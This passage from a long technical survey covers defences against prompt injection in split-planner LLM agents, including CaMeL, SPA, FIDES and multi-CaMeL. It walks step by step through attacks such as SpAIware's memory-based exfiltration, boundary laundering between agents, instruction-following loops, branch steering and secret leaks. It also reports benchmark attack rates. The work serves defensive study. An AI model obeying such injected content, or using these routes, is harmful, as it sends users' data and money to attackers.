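Pasted text is harder to deal with because the software can't tell which sentences the user wrote. Willison, Dongol and Girrens and Wang all assume that everything in the user's request is trustworthy. An interface could encourage people to attach a document instead of pasting it, because the controller can store an attachment under a variable name like any other data.

**Long-term memory** can bring untrusted text back after the conversation in which the agent read it. The best-known case is an attack on ChatGPT that the security blog Embrace The Red disclosed in September 2024 and named SpAIware. ChatGPT had a feature that saved facts about the user and supplied them to the model in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack, which went as follows:

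1. The user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contained hidden instructions.
2. The instructions got the model to call its own memory tool and save a new "memory".
3. The memory told the model to include an image from the attacker's server in its answers and to put the conversation into the image's address.
4. Every new conversation began with this memory in the model's context, so everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied went to the attacker.

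The image could be invisible. The user didn't have to visit the page again, and closing the conversation didn't help.

OpenAI had known about the image route since April 2023. In December 2023 it added a check on web addresses, but only to the web version of ChatGPT, and it later released the Mac and Android apps without the check. When the blog's author reported in May 2024 that web pages could write false memories, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. A month later he sent a demonstration that combined the two faults. The September fix for the Mac app closed the image route but didn't stop web pages from writing memories. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which a shared file writes instructions into ChatGPT's memory, and the model carries out the attacker's task before it answers any question.

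SpAIware worked against ChatGPT, which was an ordinary exposed agent with no split. A split agent would have the same weakness if its planner read from a memory that could contain the quarantined model's answers. Nothing hostile would reach the planner when the agent first read the page, but in a later session the planner would read the page's instructions from memory as part of its trusted context.

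### When one agent's data becomes another's request

Developers increasingly build an assistant out of several agents. The main one, the orchestrator, divides up the user's request and calls specialised agents as if they were tools. Each specialised agent treats the orchestrator as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system isn't safe even when every agent in it runs CaMeL.

Their example has an orchestrator, a database agent that can run queries and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. All three used GPT-5.2 and had no policies switched on, so control-flow integrity was the only protection. The user asked for a summary of all the job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the information to an outside address. The run went like this:

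1. The orchestrator's planner wrote a program with three steps: get the applicant data from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise it, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent's planner wrote a program with a single query. The controller ran it and returned the records, including the planted instruction, without showing them to either planner.
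3. The quarantined model wrote a summary, and the instruction survived in it.
4. The orchestrator's controller inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent received that message as its user's request, so its planner read all of it. It wrote a program with two calls, one to send the Slack message to Julie and one to email the applicants' details to the attacker.

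The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs as they would have without the attack, and the notification agent followed its own plan exactly. Each agent therefore kept its control-flow integrity, yet the system sent an email that nobody had requested. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted request by crossing from one agent to another. The orchestrator's plan had also broken the fourth premise, because it passed the message as an ordinary value to a tool that treats its input as instructions.

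Protecting each agent separately still helps. Peters-Gill and colleagues recreated an earlier attack, OMNI-Leak, in which text in a public database gets a database agent to also query a private database. The attack failed in all five trials because the injected text would have had to change the plan of the same agent that fetched it.

They also prove that the job-applicant case is not an isolated one. The theorem covers systems in which agents form a tree, each taking requests from a single parent. It assumes that the agents are reasonably capable, meaning that for any two tools an agent has (counting other agents as tools), some request will make it call the first and use the result in its call to the second. Under that assumption, no such system with more than one agent has control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

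The proof has two cases. If an agent with such a tool has another agent below it, some request makes it call the tool and then send the lower agent an instruction that depends on the result. If the agent has only a parent above it, some request makes the parent ask the agent for the tool's result and then call the agent again with an instruction based on that answer. In both cases, a planner writes its plan from a request that untrusted data has shaped. The theorem proves that a vulnerable request always exists, but not that every request is vulnerable or that the planner will obey the injected text when it reads it.

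The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. In the original system, the orchestrator inserts the summary into the request:

```
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie on Slack: {summary}")
```

In multi-CaMeL, the request and the data travel separately:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner reads only `message`, never the text of the summary. Its program can fetch the summary by name while it runs, just as it would fetch a web page. The orchestrator's instructions are to use the channels this way, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the orchestrator following them, because the controller rejects any call whose `message` depends on something a tool returned. The controller also passes on the record of where each value came from, so policies still work in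 the notification agent.

Under this rule, if we replace each call to another agent in the orchestrator's plan with that agent's plan, we get a single large plan that depends only on trusted text. The contents of the notes or the database can still determine which branch runs.

To test the repair, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into a benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. They kept the tasks and attacks but divided the tools in each environment among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. Each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration:

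| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% comes to about nine successful attacks in 4,745, and every one was a case of boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted the agent to look at Dora's and Eve's websites and send them feedback. The orchestrator copied Dora's entire web page, including the attacker's instruction, into a message for the Slack agent. The Slack agent's planner followed the instruction and sent a malicious link to a third person, Alice.

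These figures are weak evidence of how common boundary laundering would be. The attack texts were not designed to pass through one agent and persuade the next, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. An attacker who knew the system would write text aimed at the planner at the end of the chain. The theorem is a better reason to adopt multi-CaMeL, because it shows that the weakness is always present.

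The extra protection reduces task success fairly little in a system that already uses CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance jobs for teams of agents, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the additional drop was under one point. Some successful runs accomplished little, though. In a multi-CaMeL run that the researchers count as completing the task about Dora and Eve, the feedback was generic praise that the planner had written before any model had read the websites.

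Multi-CaMeL covers only the tree arrangement. Agents that share a memory, communicate as peers or keep a history of past exchanges have more channels for passing text to each other, and each of those channels would need the same separation.

### Replanning after errors

A plan that the planner writes before seeing any data will often fail, for instance because the notes give the wrong title for a document. CaMeL then shows the planner the error and asks for a new plan. But by then the agent has read untrusted content, and the error message can quote it. If no document matches the title in the notes, a typical message would repeat that title, which the attacker may have written.

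CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce this danger. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that this gives no formal guarantee. The loop that asks for new programs is ordinary code outside the interpreter, so each attempt starts with a clean record even though it depends on what happened in the last one. (Repeated attempts can also leak secrets, which is a problem for labels and policies.)

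The repairs that CaMeLoT requests don't have this flaw, because it checks the program before any tool runs, so the feedback can't contain anything from outside. This check only catches faults visible in the program itself. SPA and multi-CaMeL never request a second program after a failure. SPA runs the planner once per request, and if the plan is invalid, breaks a policy or hits an error, the user gets a failure notice.

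Garby and colleagues found a less drastic solution. Their agent, Randori, first runs its program in a simulation where all the data is harmless. The planner can see every error there and rewrite the program as many times as necessary. When the program works, the controller runs it on the real data, with no retries. Ruling out retries also prevents an agent from making the same payment twice because its first program failed halfway. The simulation can't reveal problems that arise only with the real data, such as a wrong title in somebody's notes.

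### Successive requests

An agent that remembers earlier requests has to replan after reading untrusted content, because each new request needs a new plan. Girrens and Wang designed SPA for this situation. In their example, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and the attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the planner reads the stored invoice to find out what the user means, it also reads the malicious instruction.

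SPA's planner has to identify the invoice without reading it. When a plan finishes, the controller stores each result as a value, a label and a description. The description gives the form of the data, the request that produced it, what the planner needed it for and what it represents. The planner wrote the last two on Monday, before the agent fetched anything. On Tuesday, the planner reads in the description that there is a stored invoice from Acme with an amount and an account number, and writes a plan to retrieve the invoice and make the payment. The controller looks up the values only when it runs the plan.

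The instruction in the invoice therefore never reaches a planner. The account number is still the attacker's, and control-flow integrity does not prevent a payment to it. SPA blocks the payment using the stored label that marks the number as untrusted.

To test this, Girrens and Wang turned the 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests. When a result from an earlier request was available, the planner correctly retrieved it 95.4% of the time, although it saw only the result's description. Without label checks, SPA completed 62.5% of the tasks. Letting the planner read the stored values raised this to 65.9%. Hiding the values therefore made little difference overall, but in the banking tasks it lowered completion from 81.3% to 56.2%.

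The security results are less informative. The attack success rate was 0.3% with the values hidden and 0.6% with the values visible. With label checks on as well, it was 0.2%, or about two attacks, and AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks try to take over the agent as soon as it reads them, and that few contain anything that would work a day later. SpAIware is better evidence that delayed instructions are a real threat.

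### The controller's own code

The third premise is the most conventional, since the controller is ordinary software, which programmers know how to test and verify. SPA keeps its controller simple by having the planner write in a language with only six kinds of step, and the controller can't add, remove or reorder the steps the planner writes. CaMeL's interpreter has to handle a large part of Python, which leaves more room for error. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserts it into a longer string.

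For a single agent, this mistake would affect only policies. It could be more serious in a system of several agents, because the orchestrator in the job-applicant example built its message by inserting a summary into a longer text. Multi-CaMeL has to detect that such a message contains untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built it on CaMeL's interpreter, and they admit that the interpreter can still miss the influence of untrusted data when that data determines which branch runs. Their separation of channels is sound as a design, but the current program may not always enforce it.

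### Tasks that consist of following instructions

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and do what it says. A planner can't list the right calls in advance, because they are in the file. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the planner found a clever way around the problem. It wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, roughly like this:

```
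steps = ask_quarantined("What does the file say to do?", file, Steps)
for step in steps:
    if step.tool == "send_money":
        send_money(step.recipient, step.amount)
    if step.tool == "update_password":
        update_password(step.password)
    ...
```

This loop carries out whatever instructions the file contains, even though the planner never read the file and the controller followed the original plan exactly. The agent satisfies the definition of control-flow integrity because the plan allows every call it can make. An attacker who can edit the file therefore has as much freedom as they would without the split.

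Attacks got through in this way in two runs, one with each of the two models that Garby and colleagues tried. They had classed both as attacks that the split should stop without policies, because the user's task would not normally need the calls. Only four of the 949 attacks on single requests succeeded against SPA without label checks, and all four were on this same task. In both systems, the attacks failed once the researchers turned policies on. But a policy that stops the agent from making payments described in an untrusted file will also stop the payments that the user wanted.

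A single general tool can have the same effect as the loop. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes a program such as "find the upvote button under this post and click it", and a quarantined model finds the button's position. *Secure-CUA* (2026) reports an attack on this system in a simulated web forum. Text disguised as a moderator's notice led the quarantined model to return the position of a different button, and the agent downvoted somebody else's post. The program ran unchanged, with one search and one click, but a click can do anything the screen offers, so an attacker who controls the position can choose among those actions. A tool that runs commands on the user's computer would be worse if the plan let untrusted text supply the command.

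Developers can therefore secure some of the premises much better than others. They can keep the controller small, verify it and prevent replanning after the agent has read real data. They can keep stored results and messages from other agents out of the planner's prompt. They can also review the tool descriptions, as long as they don't let users connect any tool they like. They have little control over what users paste into their requests.

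A plan can easily avoid treating content as instructions for the request about Bob, but not when the right actions depend on the contents of a file or to-do list. Foerster and colleagues note that this is a basic limit of both CaMeL and FIDES. A developer can reject plans that contain an open-ended loop, but the agent will then refuse such tasks. The developer can instead allow a loop that is restricted to a short list of harmless actions. For example, an assistant that works through a to-do list might be able to set reminders and draft replies but not send anything. An attacker who adds an item to the list could then still make the assistant set a reminder or draft a reply.

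## What summaries, extracted values and fixed-choice answers can carry

Even if an attacker cannot add to the plan, the plan still uses the quarantined model's answers. In Dongol's formal model of a split agent, untrusted content can affect a run only through the values the plan computes with, which include these answers. Some answers leave an attacker far more options than others. A summary of the meeting notes can be almost any text, while the answer to "Do the notes name a document?" may only be yes or no.

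An answer from the quarantined model can do harm in three ways. It can contain a new instruction, which is dangerous if the planner reads it. It can be false, so that a correct plan has the wrong result. It can contain a secret from the text the model read, which leaks if the answer ends up where the attacker can see it.

| Answer | Can it contain a new instruction? | Example of a false answer | How much of a secret can it contain? |
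|---|---|---|---|
| Free summary | Yes | "Bob has left the company" | Whole passages |
| Extracted string | Yes, if the format leaves room for words | The attacker's address in place of Bob's | A password or a short passage |
| Number | Not in words, though a long number or a list of numbers can encode text | An invoice total with an extra zero | An account number or a login code |
| Choice from a list | No, only a choice among options the attacker didn't write | A complaint filed as spam | A few bits per answer |
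| Yes or no | No | "Yes, the goods have arrived" | One bit per answer |

A narrower form leaves less room for instructions and secrets, but it does nothing to make the answer true.

### Free text

A hijacked quarantined model can repeat an injection in its summary, as a sub-agent can. A model that works properly may do so too, because an accurate summary of text containing an instruction may well mention it. This is why Willison bans showing such summaries to the planner.

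In the dual-model pattern, only the user reads the summary, but an attacker may still have shaped it. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which could lead the user to think there was nothing worth reading. An attacker could also use the summary to tell the user that a supplier has a new phone number, when the number is really the attacker's.

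Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a failure of the defence. One of AgentDojo's travel cases counts an attack as successful if certain text appears in the agent's answer, which can happen when an agent quotes hotel reviews word for word without obeying anything in them. Garby and colleagues report that such quoting accounts for one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation and the only one against another system, TACIT. Costa and colleagues discount such cases in their own results as text-to-text attacks, which change what the agent writes but not what it does. That is reasonable for measuring hijacking, but the attacker still gains something, because a user may trust a recommendation from their own assistant more than the same words on a hotel's page.

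The text can also persuade the user to leak data. To stop leaks through links, Willison recommends allowing only links that match approved patterns on trusted sites, but he also describes an attack that needs no link. The injected text makes the quarantined model encode everything in its prompt as an unreadable string and write a summary that offers the user a small reward for pasting the string into a website. Willison is generally sceptical of using AI to detect attacks, but he might make an exception for a model that warns users about such requests. Such a model can be overcautious, because a false alarm only gives the user an unnecessary warning.

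Other people may receive the text too. If an injection rewrites the schedule that the assistant emails to the user's boss, the false version arrives under the user's name. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, a defence that distinguishes arguments that carry authority, such as a recipient, from arguments that are only content. PACT aims to stop untrusted text from determining the first kind, and its stated scope excludes harmful text inside content that the agent is allowed to send. The distinction is practical and doesn't separate harmful arguments from harmless ones, because a false message from a known colleague can do a lot of damage.

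### Extracted strings and data-flow attacks

Replacing Bob's address with the attacker's is a data-flow attack, which leaves the plan intact but corrupts a value that the plan uses.

Specifying a format offers little protection. In Willison's illustration of CaMeL, the quarantined model must return an email address, so the controller can reject an answer such as "search the mailbox". An attacker's address would still pass the check, because it is also a valid email address.

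The attacker can make the quarantined model return his address by adding an instruction to the notes or by replacing Bob's address there with his own. Girrens and Wang stress that a data-flow attack needs no explicit malicious instruction. Training the quarantined model to resist injections would help against the added instruction but not the replaced address, because a model that returns the address in the notes has answered the question correctly.

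A plan is safer if it takes fewer values from untrusted text. Garby and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that must find an email and send its author a reminder about a meeting. An attacker has added a postscript, supposedly from the author, asking for a cancellation notice instead. An ordinary agent sent the cancellation, but an agent with a separate planner sent the reminder, because the planner had written the subject and message into its program before anything read the email. The quarantined model supplied only the recipient's address, so the team's security proof covers the subject and message but not the recipient. If the program had looked up the address in the user's contacts, the email could not have changed the recipient either. In Bob's case, the same change would still let the attacker control the document's title, but not where the document goes.

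Extracted strings can also carry instructions and secrets. A file name has room for a short command, so the controller should store it under a variable name like any other untrusted text. A quarantined model that has read a password in the notes could return it as the document's "title", which the plan would then use in a search. An attacker who can see the search would learn the password. The quarantined model can only return secrets it has been given, which is a good reason to show it one document at a time.

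### Constrained decoding and fixed choices

Willison's exception for fixed categories relies on the controller to check the finished answer. Many systems now use constrained decoding, which enforces the categories while the model is writing.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. With constrained decoding, the software first rules out every token that would break the required format, then picks from the rest. If "yes" and "no" are the only permitted answers, the output will be one of them even if an injection makes other text much more probable. Checking the finished answer instead gives the same assurance about its form, but the controller may have to discard an answer and ask again.

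The model can still choose the wrong option with both methods. They can also force a wrong answer if no option fits, so a list should normally include a choice such as "other" or "unclear".

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues include an answer's type in its label. They rank the types by how much information they can hold, with yes-or-no answers at the bottom, choices from a list above them and free strings at the top. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted string. This is a form of endorsement, an explicit decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted.

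Their example is a request to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES handles it in five steps:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads the emails, and the controller stores them in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner uses `inspect` to read that answer.
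4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model for the details of the event, which the controller stores without showing them to the planner.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the name of the stored details.

The planner receives only a yes or no, but even that makes its context untrusted, so a policy that allows only actions chosen from trusted sources would block the last step. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is unlikely to deliver an injection by itself, so a looser policy may allow the step. The answer could instead identify which of several tasks the emails call for, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. This makes the agent more useful, but it also lets whoever writes the emails influence which of those tasks the agent performs.

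FIDES's published results don't show how well the rule works. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo evaluation because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that classifies an incoming email and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The attacker can influence which category the agent picks but can't write his own subject. Their version of the rule lets a value become trusted only if it is on a list. Any other value stays untrusted, so tools that require trusted input will reject it, but the program can keep running. The list has to be fixed in advance, because a program that could extend it while running might add whatever the attacker had supplied. They have not yet proved a formal limit on how much influence the attacker can still have.

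### Restricting what passes between two agents

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) made the exception the main channel between the two models. Their quarantined agent may send the privileged one whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list vetted by the developer, but never free text. It can combine several of these into a record called a handoff. Any text the task needs goes into a variable the privileged agent can't read.

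Numbers are allowed because an instruction needs words. But a series of numbers can stand for letters, and a planner might decode it, so Jacob and colleagues set a small limit on the length of lists. A single number with thousands of digits could also encode text, and their general definition of a whole number has no upper limit. Developers can close this gap by setting a range, as the team did for the scores in their shopping agent.

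They built three agents for jobs in which the planner has to know something about the untrusted text, and compared each with an undefended version:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
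| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The shopping agent looks for a product that matches the user's request and reads customer reviews before buying. The attacker adds text to one review of the right product, falsely warning that the product is illegal and telling the agent to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. A hijacked quarantined agent can give its review misleading scores, but one bad score among many barely moves a median. An attacker who writes most of a product's reviews could still control the medians, and could mislead human shoppers the same way.

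The scheduling agent emails another person to agree on a meeting time. In the attack, that person asks for the user's whole calendar, including event descriptions. The defended version reduces the email thread to a list of time slots from a fixed set, and a model that never sees the thread writes the replies. The meeting description goes into a hidden variable and from there into the user's calendar, so an assistant that later reads the calendar would have to treat that entry as untrusted. The agent's replies also necessarily disclose some of the times when the user is free, and someone who keeps declining proposed times could learn much of the user's schedule for the week.

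Fixing bugs requires a much larger handoff. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns a category of bug, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious regions in the code, each with a file number, line numbers and a role. A second model sees only this handoff and a clean copy of the code, and writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the bug report returns the number of the best plan. The privileged agent then uses the handoff and that plan to edit the code. It never reads the bug report, which is probably why it fixes far fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues say the wording of real reports matters a lot for repairs, and they needed considerable testing to design this handoff.

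The three zeros follow from the design, as long as the software enforces the types. They show that commands don't get through. The team excludes misinformation from its threat model but acknowledges that an attacker could fill the handoff with misleading values. For example, a malicious bug report might direct the agent to the lines that check passwords and classify them as a logic flaw. The agent would then look for something to change in correct code.

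### How much information an answer can hold

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from eight options at most three. If the reader can also fail to answer and the planner can detect the failure, a yes-or-no question has three possible outcomes and carries up to about 1.6 bits.

The bits carried by separate answers add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ cases, or 1,048,576, which is enough to identify any six-digit login code. Free text can carry far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 200-token summary carries up to about 3,300 bits. Most token combinations are gibberish, so real sentences carry much less, but even a small fraction of 3,300 bits is enough for an instruction.

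The limit applies to each answer, so it restricts little if the planner can keep asking questions. *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes a commercial product in which the main agent can't see a tool's output. The agent can ask a quarantined model multiple-choice questions about the output, but it gets back only the number of an option. In one example, a bug report on GitHub contains a hidden instruction to publish secret keys. The agent asks whether the report contains a request, which of five types it is, whether it mentions specific files and whether it is urgent. The four answers can distinguish 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 cases, or about 5.3 bits, and the hidden instruction doesn't reach the main agent.

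Iskhakov argues that numbers can't contain instructions, and for these four questions that seems right. But the main agent writes new questions as it learns more. If it asked what the report's author wants and offered "publish the keys" as a possible answer, the quarantined model could select it, and the agent would have supplied the attacker's words itself. Iskhakov gives no success rates, so it's unclear how often this would happen. A developer can reduce the risk by writing the questions in advance or limiting their number.

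A running limit also helps protect secrets. In *PLANTWIN*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a planner that runs on another company's servers and shouldn't learn the details of the user's files. The planner sees only restricted descriptions, such as a file's type and how risky it is to change. One description reveals little, but several can identify a file, especially to someone who already knows what kind of project it belongs to. Software on the user's side therefore keeps a disclosure budget for each file across the whole conversation. In a test on 60 tasks, the full system lost less than 2.2% of its usefulness.

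However, a restricted answer is safe from injection because of how the privileged agent uses it, not because it holds few bits. Suppose the bug-fixing agent works on a project with 4,096 files of 1,000 lines each. Identifying one region of code takes 35 bits: 12 for the file number, about 10 each for the first and last line numbers, and 3 for a choice from the eight possible roles. Ten regions take 350 bits, and the 52 bug categories and three sizes of fix add about 7 more. The handoff can therefore hold as much information as 21 tokens of free text, which is enough for a harmful command. It is safer than free text of that length because the privileged agent treats the values as places in the code and doesn't read them as a sentence.

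The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure the harm it can do. Suppose a user tells the agent to pay a supplier's invoice if the delivery note confirms that everything has arrived. The planner asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the note, and a false "yes" releases the full amount. That single bit is enough to lose the money, whereas 3,300 bits of false restaurant reviews may lead only to a bad dinner. FIDES's rule is a sensible way to keep instructions out of the planner's context, but a policy that accepts every yes-or-no answer because it is small would accept the false "yes" about the delivery.

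With a yes-or-no question, a developer can work out what the agent would do after each answer and decide whether an attacker should be able to choose between them, which nobody can do for every possible summary. In the invoice example, the developer would see that a stranger's delivery note can trigger a payment, and could require confirmation from the user or from the warehouse's own records.

### The payment file

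The hardest case to classify comes from AgentDojo's banking tasks. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. A planner that never sees the file can write a correct program that reads the file, extracts the account number and amount, and still sends the money to the attacker.

Garby and colleagues tested their agent, Randori, in 1,296 attacked runs with three models. Only two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and this combination of task and attack. Garby and colleagues report that the same combination was the other successful attack in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's developers placed it outside their threat model.

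Randori was vulnerable because it lets the planner endorse values from a file that the user has told it to act on. Restricting endorsement to short lists would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked honest payments to anyone the user hadn't paid before, because their account numbers wouldn't be on a list. Garby and colleagues argue that the user's request justifies trusting the file. They say that a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file has let the file's contents determine the account, and that the endorsement only records that decision.

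On this view the attack isn't a prompt injection, because the user wanted the agent to act on the file, not just read it. Jacob and colleagues define an injection as input that makes a model deviate from its assigned task, and the agent did exactly what it was assigned. A human clerk with the same orders would also have paid a well-forged bill. Garby and colleagues call the attack semantic and consider it out of scope for defences that track where data comes from, because recognising it would require judging whether the request in the file looks suspicious.

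There is also a good case for calling it an injection. The user meant to trust the person who sent the bill, not whoever last edited the file. The attacker has used text in a file to direct a payment, which is what people fear from prompt injection, and AgentDojo counts it as a successful attack. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) includes "judgment manipulation" among the things an agent should resist, meaning hostile content that sways an agent's decision without the agent mistaking it for a command. It holds that a decision should depend only on the parts of the untrusted data that are relevant to the task. That standard doesn't settle the matter, because the account number is as relevant to paying a bill as anything else in it. But the paper also requires that data reaching a tool come from an appropriate source, and a file that strangers can edit is a poor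 source for a bank account number.

The definition of prompt injection used elsewhere favours the first answer, at least when the attacker forges the bill. But the attacker could also leave the real bill in place and add a line telling the quarantined model to report a different account number. That is plainly an injection, because the model was only meant to extract the number from the file. The controller receives the same false number either way and makes the same payment. A quarantined model that resists injections would ignore the added line, but it would still accurately report the false number from a forged bill. To catch both attacks, the agent needs to compare the account number with something the attacker can't edit, such as the user's record of earlier payments to the same company.

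## Untrusted answers that choose between branches of a plan

Few useful requests lead to the same steps whatever the agent finds. For the invoice that the agent should pay only if the delivery note confirms full delivery, the planner has to write a condition whose outcome it can't know:

```
arrived = ask_quarantined("Does this note confirm full delivery?", note, YesNo)
if arrived:
    pay(supplier, amount)
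else:
    tell_user("The delivery is incomplete.")
```

If the supplier's account and the amount come from the user, the quarantined model's answer never becomes part of a payment or a message. The planner also wrote the lines for both actions before any model read the delivery note. But the answer still decides which action happens, so it works as a control signal.

An attacker who gets a false "yes" makes the agent pay for goods that never came. He hasn't added an action or corrupted an argument, because the payment was already in the plan and the right amount goes to the right account. Foerster and colleagues call it branch steering when false evidence sends the plan down the branch the attacker prefers. A policy that checks only the payment's arguments would approve it, because the user supplied both.

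Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, group branch steering with corrupted values under the name "outcome manipulation". They contrast it with control-flow hijacking, in which the attacker creates new actions or branches. Control-flow integrity, as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, therefore doesn't rule out steering. (Branches can also leak secrets, which is a matter for labels and policies.)

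### Planning for an unseen screen

In AgentDojo, an attacker has few branches to influence. Foerster and colleagues analysed CaMeL's plans for the benchmark and found an average of 3.7 branches per plan. About four fifths of the conditions depended only on values inside the plan, such as loop counters.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen need far more branches. An ordinary one takes a screenshot after every action and then picks the next. In the system that Foerster and colleagues built, the planner writes the entire program before anything looks at the screen. It doesn't know whether a browser is open, which page it shows or whether a cookie notice covers the page. The planner's instructions tell it to deal with each uncertainty in the same way:

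1. **Observe.** The program asks the quarantined model to describe the screen, or fetches the text of the page.
2. **Verify.** A separate call compares that description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** The interpreter takes the matching branch. If the branch needs a click, the program calls a function named `find`, in which the quarantined model returns the screen position of an element that the planner has described.

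After each click, the program checks whether the screen changed and can try another description if it didn't. For the task "Browse the natural products database", one plan first checked whether the screen showed a website, an empty search page or the desktop, and had steps for each. It also had four descriptions of a button that might dismiss a cookie notice.

The resulting plans are long:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, without the scheme | Computer use, with the scheme |
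|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run. A false answer at any of the 24 branches in the last row could change what the agent does.

### Tasks completed and tokens used

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, of which software can check 339. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks without any defence, with one attempt of up to 15 steps at each. With Claude as the quarantined model and five attempts at each task, each with a fresh plan, the split system solved 62 of those 109, which is the source of the claim that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. On the first attempt it solved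 31, or 28%. A user would also have to recognise which attempt had worked, and any mistakes in the others would already have happened.

The study also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, from a success rate of 24.4% to 29.0%. But this comparison gives the split system three attempts and UI-TARS alone one, and it counts the 30 uncheckable tasks as successes for both. On the first attempt, the split system solved 51 of the 339 checkable tasks, while UI-TARS alone solved 60.

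The observe, verify, act scheme raised the number of tasks the split system solved within three attempts from 11 to 35, out of the 60 that UI-TARS could solve alone. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of quarantined model. With three very different quarantined models, the system solved between 65% and 68% of those 60 tasks within five attempts, while with nine different planners it solved between 4 and 12 tasks from a set of 17.

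Later tests had mixed results. *Secure-CUA* reports that the same design completed 13% of 400 web tasks, averaged over three quarantined models from 2026, compared with 55% for undefended agents. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, made a fairer comparison by allowing defended and undefended agents five attempts each. Their successor system, COBRA, completed 38.8% of 361 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, while Claude Sonnet 5 alone completed 51.0%.

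The extra cost depends on how often the planner runs. On the set of 17 tasks, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost $5.40. A version based on FIDES solved about as many tasks, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost $76.07, because its planner rereads the full history at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also had to give the FIDES planner the results of its checks, since it couldn't otherwise choose its next step based on them. To limit how much information it could get through repeated questions, they capped each run at 70 function calls and each stored value at five uses.

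### A fake cookie notice and an altered advertisement

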